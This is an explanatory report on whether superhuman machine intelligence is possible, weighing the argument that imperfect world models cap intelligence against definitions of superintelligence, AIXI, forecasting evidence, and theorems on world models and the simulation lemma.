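# Is superhuman intelligence possible? The argument from the limits of modelling

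## What would count as superhuman intelligence, and what would count as a limit on it?

Superhuman machine intelligence is a hypothetical level of ability at which a computer system does intellectual work better than the most capable people. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher David Chalmers quotes this passage at the start of his own analysis in *The Singularity*. People who doubt that such a machine is possible give several kinds of reason. One is that intelligence has a ceiling, because every choice rests on an imperfect model of the world and must be made before anyone can perfect that model.

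Judging that conclusion requires defining "superhuman" and "ceiling". "Superhuman" can mean better than people at one thing or at nearly everything, and "people" can mean individuals or whole professions. "Ceiling" can mean anything from a finite limit, however high, to a limit roughly where we are now.

### Better at one task, better at almost all

Chess programs are far stronger than any human player, and AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* gives chess as its example of a narrow domain in which machines are ahead. But that strength may not help at all with other tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. So calling a system "superhuman" at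 one task means that it is better than the best people at that task, and implies nothing about its ability at others.

The general case is usually called superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people in almost every field, from scientific creativity to wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* words the definition slightly differently, and Sotala uses that version in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*. It requires an intellect far better than people at thinking "in virtually all domains of interest".

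The book also describes three kinds of superintelligence, summarised in Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 5* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but so fast that the outside world seems very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is strongest at work that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, just as people can do things that no chimpanzee can be trained to do. Bostrom thinks any of the three could eventually build the other two, which would make the division less important in the long run.

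The division matters for an argument about limits because an obstacle to one kind of superhuman intelligence may not be an obstacle to another. If a decision is due in an hour, a mind that runs a thousand times faster than ours has, in effect, six weeks to think about it. But if the available observations do not contain the answer, neither a faster mind nor a larger committee will find it. Sotala associates quality with a different ability, which is how much an agent can learn from a small number of observations about which of its actions will succeed.

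Companies and scientific communities can already do things that no individual can, which raises the question of whom a machine has to beat. Bostrom argued in 1998 that these collectives are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The wiki entry *Collective superintelligence*, which follows the 2014 book, also excludes them, but because it requires a collective to vastly outperform every current cognitive system across many very general domains.

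*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, has since set a higher standard. It uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all of them. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify as ASI because each is superhuman in only one domain. To illustrate the standard, the paper describes tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than that, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with unlimited tools they could first build a superintelligence and then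 give it the problem.

Bostrom's bar is much lower than this one, since a system could surpass every individual scientist and still fall short of a research field working for a decade. Anyone who holds that machines will stop near "the human level" therefore needs to say which level they mean. The claim is much bolder if they mean the level of the best individual. This report uses "superintelligence" in the weaker sense of being better than the best people at almost all cognitive tasks.

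### A single scale, and the agent at the top of it

These definitions compare machines with people, and Legg and Hutter wanted one that did not. They condensed several dozen definitions by psychologists and others into the statement that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then turned that statement into a formula.

An agent, written π, is anything that takes the history so far and picks the next action: a program, or a person pressing buttons. An environment, written μ, takes in the actions and returns observations, together with a number, the reward, that registers how well things are going. The environment thereby fixes the task as well as the setting. The agent's score in one environment, V, is the total reward it can expect to collect there, on a scale that stops at 1. Its universal intelligence is the sum of its scores over all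 environments that a computer could in principle simulate, each multiplied by a weight:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a twenty-bit description about a millionth. The measure is therefore average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more.

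Some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Simple ones get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the next. Legg and Hutter take the fact that we ignore the polynomial as a sign that using Occam's razor well is part of what we mean by intelligence.

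Deep Blue scores badly on this scale. Chess contributes one term with a tiny weight, and the machine gets almost no reward in nearly every other environment. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations would score higher. Legg and Hutter do not know where people would rank. They suggest that our score might be unimpressive compared with that of some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain specialises in handling input from human sense organs.

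The choice of weights has critics. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, acknowledge the objection that an average over every computable world may be the wrong measure of usefulness in ours. Legg and Veness (2011) also note, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. The dispute over weights matters less than it seems to for the question of ceilings. Under any weighting, the total is made up of performances on particular tasks, so an agent can exceed the human total only by doing better than people on some of them.

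The agent that attains the formula's maximum is AIXI, devised by Hutter. It does so by definition, because each of its actions maximises expected reward under the formula's own weights. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives simpler ones more credence. It updates these credences by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. Before each action, it considers every possible future under every hypothesis its observations haven't ruled out, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out this calculation, but programs can approximate it.

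AIXI is the most intelligent agent the theory allows, but it is far from omniscient. It starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings and must act while several hypotheses remain open. It does not get the highest reward in every environment, since its guarantee concerns only the average across environments. Legg and Hutter give an example in which intelligence leads to a worse outcome. A man lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Whoever answers yes gets the note. After twelve rounds any intelligent player will be answering yes, and in the thirteenth round the man shoots whoever does so. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Intelligence in this sense means choosing what is most likely to succeed given the available information, even though that choice sometimes fails.

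### Models, predictions, policies and the error that remains

A *model* is anything inside an agent that lets it estimate what will follow from an action. It may be a set of equations, the weights a neural network acquires in training, or something its owner cannot put into words. Sotala retells the case of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire to little effect. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and the floor then collapsed into a burning basement he had not known was there. He at first attributed his decision to extra-sensory perception, but he had a model of kitchen fires good enough for him to register that the room was too hot and too quiet for one.

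A *prediction* is the model's output for a particular case, ideally given as probabilities. A *policy* is the rule that determines the agent's next action from everything it has observed so far. The two are distinct, since an agent with a mediocre model can still have a perfect policy.

Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game is a simple example of all of these. The player guesses how many heads two coin tosses will produce. With fair coins, the probabilities of zero, one and two heads are a quarter, a half and a quarter, so the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. The remaining half is *irreducible error*, which no predictor with the same information can reduce, however intelligent it is.

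If the coins are bent so that each lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81 per cent of the time and one head only 18 per cent. A player who keeps guessing one head is now wrong in 82 rounds out of 100, while a player who has noticed the bias and guesses two is wrong in 19. The 63 extra errors come from a bad model and are avoidable. The other 19 are irreducible for anyone who knows only the bias. A high-speed camera trained on the coins in flight might reduce them, so the definition has to include the phrase "with the same information".

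### Three claims about limits

Three different claims can go under the heading "intelligence has limits":

(a) No intelligence is unlimited.

(b) On a given task there is a highest attainable level of performance.

(c) That level lies near the human one.

Anyone who denies (a) believes in something like the intellect that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which would know every force and the position of every body and would be uncertain of nothing. Hardly anyone who expects superintelligence expects an intellect like that. Genewein and colleagues state that an ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) defines superintelligence as subject to physical law.

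Claim (b) is nearly as safe, at least when information and resources are fixed. The highest level in the fair-coin game is one half. AIXI marks the highest average level over all computable tasks.

Only (c), which may be called the *human-proximity premise*, counts against superhuman machines, and it does not follow from the other two claims. If no possible agent can score more than 90 on a test, that is a ceiling whether the best person scores 89 or 40, and a proof that the ceiling exists may not show which. Sotala points out that limits to prediction do not imply that people are anywhere near those limits. Heninger and Johnson argue at length that some ceilings are low, but they still find it "a bit suspicious" to assume that human intelligence is close to the maximum. Supporting (c) requires facts about how well people do.

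Heninger and Johnson use the word *headroom* for the gap on a given task between the best human performance and the best performance any agent could reach. They observe that headroom can be small for two different reasons. One is that people are already nearly perfect at the task. Any attentive adult can avoid losing at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against one. The other is that no agent can do well, as in a fair lottery. When six numbers are drawn from 49, every ticket has the same chance of about one in 14 million, so a superintelligence would be no better than a child at picking the winning numbers. Headroom is nil in both cases. Poor human performance is therefore not evidence that a task has headroom, and a task can have a ceiling and still have headroom below it.

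It also matters to state the task exactly. No skill can improve a player's chance of matching a lottery draw, but a player who wants money can do slightly better by choosing numbers that other people avoid, because a jackpot on those numbers is less likely to be shared.

Chess has a lot of headroom above the best human play. Both players see the whole board and there are no dice, so a player's mistakes come from not looking far enough ahead or misjudging the position, not from chance. Legg and Hutter remark that looking five moves ahead is enough in noughts and crosses but not in chess. Before strong programs existed, one could have supposed that the great masters played almost perfectly, since the rules alone couldn't show otherwise. Programs disproved this by beating the best human players, but their wins give only a lower bound on the headroom, because nobody has worked out what perfect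 chess looks like.

Most tasks that people care about, such as diagnosing an illness or running a business, lie between the lottery and chess. Nobody could foresee part of the outcome, but a better model or more thought would get the rest right. Claim (c) can therefore be true of one task and false of another. Superintelligence requires superiority on almost all tasks, not all of them, so noughts and crosses alone does not count against it. The human-proximity premise would rule out superintelligence only if headroom were small across a considerable share of cognitive work.

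## What is the argument from the limits of modelling, and where is its weakest step?

No single text sets out in full the argument that imperfect models put a ceiling on intelligence. Several writers each supply a part of it, usually while arguing about something else, such as whether machines could take over the world. Put together, the parts run as follows:

1. An agent can choose well only if it can predict what its actions will lead to.
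2. Predictions come from a model of the world.
3. The world is so complex that every model of it leaves something out and is wrong somewhere.
4. Choices have deadlines, and the deadlines arrive before anyone could perfect the model.
5. Therefore every agent, however intelligent, will sometimes choose worse than it would have done with a perfect model.
6. Therefore intelligence has a ceiling.

The six statements don't mention people, so anyone who uses this argument against superhuman machines needs the further conclusion that no machine could be much more intelligent than people.

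### Who holds the premises

Both sides accept the first two premises. Sotala, who does not think the argument rules out superhuman machines, treats intelligence as the ability to predict which actions will serve one's goals. The premises are also easier to accept because the word "model" covers so much. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, counts the unpleasant taste of a bitter berry as an implicit prediction that the food will cause illness, even though the animal that spits it out has not reasoned about poison. On a reading this broad, hardly any successful behaviour could do without a model.

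Sotala names two defenders of the premise that every model is wrong somewhere, the AI researcher Monica Anderson (2010) and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2016). Both argue that the complexity of the environment limits how well anyone can predict it, and that this limit on prediction also limits intelligence.

Lawrence's argument, which Sotala quotes at length in an early draft of his paper, starts from how much computation exact simulation takes. Suppose each day can turn out in ten ways that matter. A week then has ten million possible histories, and each further day multiplies the number by ten. Nobody can work through them all, so a forecaster has to simplify, for example by treating a crowd as copies of an average person. The simplified model will differ from the world in ways its maker does not know, which Lawrence calls model uncertainty. These errors accumulate as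 the forecast runs forward and eventually overwhelm it. More computing power is little help by then, because reducing model uncertainty takes exponentially more computation. Lawrence compares this to machining, where no tool can cut with infinite precision, and concludes that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be.

Sotala adds that a lack of data also limits prediction. Weather forecasters have few measurements compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary, and small errors in the starting values grow with time. For many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead would require exponentially more measurements. A long-range forecast can fail because of missing data, a simplified model or too little computing time, and forecasters usually face all three at once. Heninger and Johnson find similar limits using chaos theory.

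Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, defends the premise about deadlines most clearly. He argues that an agent that tried to build a complete model of its surroundings and work out every consequence of every option before acting would never act. AI researchers call this the frame problem, and Heylighen illustrates it with chess. With about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns in a game, there are 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. Outside games and texts, there is no fixed list of things that could happen next, so the number of possibilities has no bound. Faster hardware cannot fix this, because even a computer made of all the matter in the universe could not finish the search.

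But computers beat every human player at chess without examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ games. They ignore most of the possibilities and examine the promising ones. Heylighen similarly attributes the success of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to training that leads the network straight to the few continuations that are plausible in the context, without searching through the rest. The frame problem rules out exhaustive search for both people and machines, but it doesn't settle how good the shortcuts can get. In chess, machines have much better shortcuts than we do.

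### What the premises establish

If all four premises are true, statement 5 follows as long as the errors in an agent's model sometimes affect its choices, and over enough choices they will. Statement 5 gives us claim (a) from the previous section, that no intelligence is unlimited.

Statement 5 does not establish a ceiling below perfection without further assumptions. Suppose there were an endless series of agents, of which the first gets half of its choices wrong, the next a third, the next a quarter, and so on. They all make mistakes, but for each agent there is a better one, so there is no ceiling short of perfection. To get a lower ceiling, we have to hold the agents' resources fixed. If they all have the same observations, some error is unavoidable for all of them. If they also have the same computer and deadline, only finitely many programs fit into the computer's memory, so at least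 one does as well as any other. This gives claim (b), that a given task has a highest attainable level of performance. But that level depends on the agents' resources, so a machine with better instruments, more past data or a faster processor has a higher ceiling than a person who faces the same decision on the same day.

Claim (c), that the ceiling is near the human level, does not follow at all. One way to see this is to run the argument at an earlier date. Ten million years ago the world was already too complex for any animal to model perfectly, and animals already had to act before their models were perfect. All four premises were true. If they showed that nothing can be much more intelligent than the most intelligent creature alive, they would have shown it then, and humans could not have evolved. The argument therefore needs another premise:

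7. People are already close to the ceiling.

This is the human-proximity premise, and it is the argument's weakest step. It might be true of some tasks, but the other premises don't support it, and without it they are compatible with machines that surpass us by any margin. In the passage from Lawrence, for example, Lawrence says that intelligence probably has a limit but doesn't say where it is. A reader could accept every sentence and still expect the limit to be far above us.

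### What Sotala and DeepMind reply

Sotala replied to Anderson and Lawrence that the limits to prediction need not lie near the human level. He also argued that these limits don't show that a machine would take a long time to get from below our level to above it.

His draft supports this with evidence from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch before a given date. The organisers graded them by Brier score, on a scale from 0 for perfect foresight to 2, where guessing scores 0.5. At the end of the first year, the best participants, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had improved to 0.07. They also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others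 predicted events 100 days away, although most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects.

The superforecasters' results show that world politics is more predictable than the ordinary participants' scores alone would suggest, and that most people are well below the limit on this task. But superforecasters are people too, so their results do not show how far below that limit they are themselves.

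Sotala also reports evidence for the other side. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein hold that expert intuition can develop only where there are stable connections between what an expert can observe and what happens next. They find almost no such connections for predicting individual stock prices or long-term political events. In Tetlock's earlier research on long-term forecasts, highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible. If so, a machine could not do it either. However, they treat poker and warfare differently. Nobody knows which card will come next, but good moves reliably improve a player's chances, so skill can still help when the outcome is unpredictable.

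According to the draft's summary, the limits of prediction hardly place a meaningful upper bound on what AI could do in practice. The revised paper's abstract omits that sentence and claims only that AI could probably still improve substantially on human intelligence. The weaker claim is better supported, because room for improvement on a few tasks does not show that most tasks have it.

*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) makes a more general point by quoting the AI researcher François Chollet, who sees "no a priori reason to assume human cognitive efficiency is an upper bound". There is no reason to expect that evolution stopped at the best possible mind, so the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks it did, or nearly did. Chollet's point is not itself evidence that better minds are possible.

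Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept even more limits than the argument's defenders mention. They list six kinds, all of which would apply to a superintelligence:

| Kind of limit | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Physics | Sending signals faster than light, erasing information without using energy, computing at unlimited speed, or storing unlimited information in a finite space |
| Real time | Speeding up an experiment that no simulation can replace, such as one on a living organism or an economy |
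| Physical manipulation | Making every conceivable arrangement of matter, or making anything instantly and without resources |
| Ignorance | Predicting or controlling the world exactly from incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements |
| Complexity | Solving every case of certain hard problems in a practicable time |
| Logic | Proving every mathematical truth, or telling of every program whether it will ever stop |

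The argument from modelling draws mainly on ignorance, complexity and real time. None of the six limits applies only to machines, and humans are a long way from some of them. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to about 120 metres a second, so the speed of light allows signals over two million times faster. It is much harder to say how far we are from other limits, such as ignorance. Genewein and colleagues note that it is hard to tell from the list whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as "curing" ageing or simulating a whole human brain.

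They still think it unlikely that AI will level off around human ability, at least if we count what many AI systems can do together. Their main reason is that digital systems have advantages that grow with computing power. Current language models can take in several books within seconds. A program can have a far larger working memory than a person. Its owners can copy it with everything it has learned, and the copies can share what they learn afterwards.

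These advantages matter for the premise about deadlines because they let a machine do more before a deadline. They also help with the incompleteness of models, since a million copies can gather more observations than one person can. The restriction to collectives is important because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, running more copies of a system does not make any one of them more intelligent. They leave open whether a large organisation of such copies would be much more capable than its members. They therefore judge a human-level plateau unlikely, but do not claim to have ruled it out.

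### Diminishing returns

The two ways to repair the argument are to give evidence for the human-proximity premise or to find a limit that applies to machines but not to people.

Heylighen comes closest to the first. He accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance in chess, coding and theorem proving. But he argues that most of our decisions concern societies, markets, ecosystems and other people, where more reasoning brings diminishing returns because reliable information runs out. Crime statistics may show roughly where and when crimes are likely, but no system could use them to predict which person will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody has data on the passing moods and circumstances that decide it. Heylighen adds, citing the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that even very capable AI may not do much better than human experts on many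 practical tasks.

That last claim is the human-proximity premise for a particular group of tasks, and it needs its own evidence, because diminishing returns alone cannot establish it. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computing power halves the avoidable errors on some task. Returns then diminish from the start, because each halving takes ten times as much computing power as the one before. Yet an agent with a million times our computing power would, after six halvings, make one sixty-fourth as many avoidable errors as we do. How much that improvement matters depends on how many avoidable errors we make now, so we still need to know that number.

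Heylighen also mentions early signs that AI agents do worse than people on open-ended research questions, and that AI has had only a modest effect on employment. Both observations are about the systems of 2026 and don't show that later systems can't exceed the human level. His own conclusion, that computation alone is unlikely to give a machine near-omniscient power, is more modest than claim (c). He also allows that programs may well come to make better decisions than people, provided that their developers stop trying to write values into them explicitly.

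### Limits that apply only to machines

The second kind of repair supposes that machines face some obstacle that people do not. Machines could then get stuck at or below our level even though better minds are possible in principle, so this repair does not require people to be near any ceiling.

One possible limit is the source of a machine's knowledge. Language models learned from texts that record what people discovered over thousands of years. Heylighen thinks they have now absorbed most of this knowledge, so further training on the same texts will add less and less. A related worry concerns systems that learn in simulations. A program can improve the design of an electric circuit by trying millions of variants in a simulator, because circuit simulators are accurate. No comparably accurate simulator exists for a company or a war, and a program that practised in an inaccurate one would learn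 things that are false.

Both points show that reasoning alone cannot give a machine knowledge that is in neither its data nor its simulator. But scientists have the same limit, which is why they run experiments. Heylighen argues that people working with AI, robots and instruments are best placed to gather new data, and that no AI system could do it alone. He may be right about how research will be organised, but it doesn't follow that a system with access to laboratories must learn less from each experiment than a person does. An experiment that takes people a year will also take a machine a year, so the need for experiments affects how quickly a machine could move ahead of us more than whether it could.

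Lawrence has suggested another difference between brains and computers. A human brain can process far more information than it can take in or communicate, and Lawrence argues that this bottleneck forces us to form deep models of the world and of each other, and to think in abstractions. A computer can exchange data so quickly that it may never need to do this, and so may never learn how. Genewein and colleagues reply that systems trained on human data do seem able to reason with human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they think it's unclear whether this is enough. If Lawrence is right, today's methods may give machines worse models than ours in some areas. We would then have reason to try other methods, such as deliberately restricting what a system can take in, but not to conclude that no method could work.

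### Landgrebe and Smith on modelling the brain

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most ambitious case for an obstacle to machine intelligence. They argue that even human-level AI is impossible, and that machines will never have the general intelligence of a crow. If they are right, there is no need to ask whether some limit above human level would stop machines.

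Their argument is about models of the brain, whereas Lawrence's is about models of the world. They claim that the only way to engineer a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human nervous system in software. Emulating a system, they say, requires a mathematical model that predicts how it will behave. Nobody can construct such a model of a complex system, and the brain is a complex system. They conclude that nobody can emulate the brain, so artificial general intelligence is impossible. They mean *mathematically* impossible, so that no improvement in data, hardware or software could help, and they compare building such a machine to building a perpetual motion machine.

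The conclusion follows from the premises, but one premise is doubtful, namely that emulation is the only route. Landgrebe and Smith's own definition of general intelligence does not require emulation. By that definition, a system qualifies if either its intelligence is equal to or greater than ours, or it copes with the problems of the world about as adequately as we do. The second alternative describes what a system achieves and leaves open how it works inside.

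Matching what a system can do does not in general require a mathematical model of that system. Evolution produced the human brain without a model of anything. AlphaGo's engineers did not need equations for the brain of a Go champion. They set up a process that adjusted a network's weights according to whether the program won, and it became better than the champions. A perfect model of a champion would have been the wrong thing to build, because it would have played only as well as the champion.

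The comparison with perpetual motion shows the same difficulty. The laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion machines of every design, whereas an argument that the brain cannot be emulated rules out only one design for an intelligent machine.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and say they reject the alternatives to emulation. Their best answer begins with AlphaGo, which they call a stunning achievement. Go has fixed rules and a confined setting, so two copies of a program can play each other and generate as much training data as their designers want. To show how different everyday life is, Landgrebe and Smith cite a book by the psychologist Roger Barker and a colleague that takes about 450 pages to record one day in the life of a seven-year-old boy in a small Kansas town and the settings he passed through. A machine with general intelligence would have to deal with an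 enormous and constantly changing range of such settings, and with the people in them, who are complex systems too. So even if its designers do not need a model of the brain, the machine will need models of things that nobody can model. Landgrebe and Smith hold that neither deep neural networks nor any other software anyone might invent can overcome this problem.

This is a better argument, but it brings us back to the premise that every model of a complex world is imperfect. People don't have predictive mathematical models of each other either, yet they hold conversations and bring up children, so imperfect models must be good enough for a great deal of intelligent behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that a brain is not a computer and does not depend on mathematical models, whereas software has nothing else to work with. They would then have to show that no computation can even *approximate*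 what brains do well enough to be as useful, which is a much stronger claim than that no exact model exists. One of their own examples of mathematical impossibility is the *n*-body problem, which asks how several bodies move under each other's gravity. They say that nobody can find an analytical solution to it, but navigators can calculate the paths step by step as accurately as they need to send spacecraft to other planets.

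We can now check whether approximation is good enough for conversation. Landgrebe and Smith's book has a section on why conversation machines are "doomed to fail". Yet Heylighen, who does not believe in all-powerful superintelligence, describes the answers of current language models as virtually indistinguishable from those of an intelligent person with very deep and broad expertise, and says users can hold long conversations with them on practically any topic. Building these models did not require modelling the human brain. Landgrebe and Smith could still insist that producing text is a long way from coping with the world, and Genewein and colleagues find clear weaknesses in today's models when they have to keep learning, handle very long tasks or plan robustly. But these are shortcomings of particular systems, and a mathematical impossibility would have to hold for every program anyone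 could write.

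## How good does a model have to be for good decisions?

The argument from modelling begins with the premises that good choices need predictions and that predictions need a model. If even a bitter taste counts as a model, an agent can meet these requirements very easily. An imperfect model matters only if competent agents need to represent the part of the world that it gets wrong, and if the mistake leaves them worse off. Theorems from control theory and machine learning are relevant to both conditions.

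### The good regulator theorem

In cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, a regulator is anything that keeps outcomes within bounds despite disturbances. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances include the bird's angle of flight, the wind and the light. The regulator is whatever in the hunter's brain adjusts the aim.

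They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is how varied the outcomes are. The entropy is zero if the same outcome occurs every time. An optimal regulator makes it as low as possible.

Suppose a regulator responds to the same state of the system in two different ways, which lead to different outcomes. It could make the outcomes less varied by always giving the response whose outcome is already more common. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes responses that have different outcomes. It might still mix responses that have the same outcome, but the simplest optimal regulator doesn't, since this serves no purpose. The state of the system then completely determines the response, and this is the sense in which Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system. They concluded that a brain, insofar as it is successful and efficient, must learn by forming models of its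 environment.

The proof doesn't support a claim this strong. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that a regulator that gives the same response in every state would also count as a model. By that standard, a wedge that holds a door open in all weathers is a model of the wind. John Wentworth, in the post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state, so the regulator has nothing to work out. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success. If we class the hunter's shots only as hits or misses, a hunter who always misses has an entropy of zero.

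Conant and Ashby admitted that some optimal regulators are not models, though they considered these unnecessarily complex. But researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) presents a new theorem that also covers these agents. It shows that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them when its sensors change. These beliefs may be trivial, so the theorem does not show that regulation takes much knowledge.

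Wentworth's own repair shows that a regulator does need a substantial model when it must be ready for many different tasks under certain conditions. Suppose it receives information in two stages, must store as little as possible in between, and learns only from the second stage which of many problems it must solve. It then has to keep everything from the first stage that could matter to any of the problems. The most compact way to do this is to store the probability of each state of the system, given what it has seen.

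### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the same idea to prove a much stronger result. Imagine a robot in a building where a stiff door opens on 70 per cent of attempts. We ask the robot to try the door 100 times and let it choose between two targets, opening it at most 60 times or opening it more than 60 times. It has to commit to a target with its first action. A competent robot will choose "more than 60". If we raise the threshold to 80, it will choose "at most 80", and it will switch at a threshold of about 70. We can therefore work out how often the door opens from the robot's choices alone. By repeating this for every state and action, we can recover a model of the whole building.

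The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent sees the current state exactly, and that the probabilities do not change over time. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other. It must also be deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

Competence has two parts. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. The *failure rate*, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance that any agent could have. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another, the estimate recovered from the agent's choices satisfies

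$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent, goals of depth 101 guarantee an estimate within 0.075 of the true probability. Goals of depth 10,001 reduce the maximum error to 0.0075. Greater depth can also make up for a higher failure rate. If an agent has only a tenth of the best possible chance of success on goals of depth 1,001, we can still estimate the probability to within about 0.07.

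The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is one in a thousand, the first of those agents could be wrong by 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so it can be competent in the theorem's sense while treating the event as impossible. If an agent's goals concern only the next step, nothing about the probabilities can be recovered. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not whether its chance of success is 90 per cent or 20.

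Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that didn't meet the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals.

An earlier theorem concerns changed conditions instead of new goals. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent that can solve a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model, a model of which things influence which. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains the intuition that an agent that keeps getting good results through all kinds of disturbance must know how the causes of those results work, how the causes of those causes work, and so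 on.

This takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged world. Before a storm, the air pressure and a barometer's needle fall together, so a sailor can plan by either. If someone bends the needle, only a sailor who knows that the pressure moves the needle, and not the other way round, will know to ignore it.

### What the world-model theorems leave open

In their 2025 paper, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices encode a model of its environment. They state that this does not show that the agent uses the model to plan, though the word "contain" in the title is easy to read that way.

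Real agents also rarely see the whole state of the world. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that cannot see all of it, and to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. Oddly, as Cifuentes discusses, the extension covers even an agent whose sensors always show the same thing. The goals concern the true state of the world, so such an agent can achieve them without noticing. If we state the goals in terms of what the agent observes, it no longer needs to know the underlying world.

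Cifuentes adds that the result may fail if agents are penalised for being slow. The best strategy in the proof is to make one informed choice at the start and then wander at random until the agent reaches the right states, which is optimal only for an agent with unlimited time. The argument from modelling is about agents with deadlines, so this version of the theorem doesn't straightforwardly apply to them.

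*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires an agent to do well only on average, a weaker condition than doing well on every goal. It shows that when part of the world is hidden, a successful agent must remember enough to distinguish any histories that its tasks require it to distinguish. But no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must register a difference that none of its goals tests.

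The premise that good choices need a model therefore holds for agents with long-range and varied goals, at least under idealised conditions. Richens and colleagues conclude that where nobody can learn an accurate model, no agent can be sure of succeeding at long tasks, and it will have to learn as it goes, at whatever speed the world allows. They apply this to "any agent, natural or artificial", so people have to satisfy the same condition. The theorem measures failure against the best possible agent, but it doesn't show how close people come to that agent.

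### What an error in the model can cost

The simulation lemma is the standard bound on how much reward an agent can lose by using an inaccurate model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work by Kearns and Singh. The agent collects a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ, the discount, is below 1. A higher γ gives distant rewards more weight. The highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99.

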